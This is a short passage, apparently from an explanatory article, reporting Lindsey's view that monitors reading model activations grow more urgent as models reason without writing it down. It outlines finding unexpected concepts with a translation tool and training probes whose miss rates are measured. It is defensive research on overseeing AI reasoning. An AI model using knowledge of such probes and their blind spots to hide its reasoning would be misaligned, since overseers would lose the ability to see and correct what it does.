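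Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Developers could use a translation tool to discover unexpected concepts, then train a probe for each one and measure how often the probe misses it. Neither step requires the concept to have its own unit.
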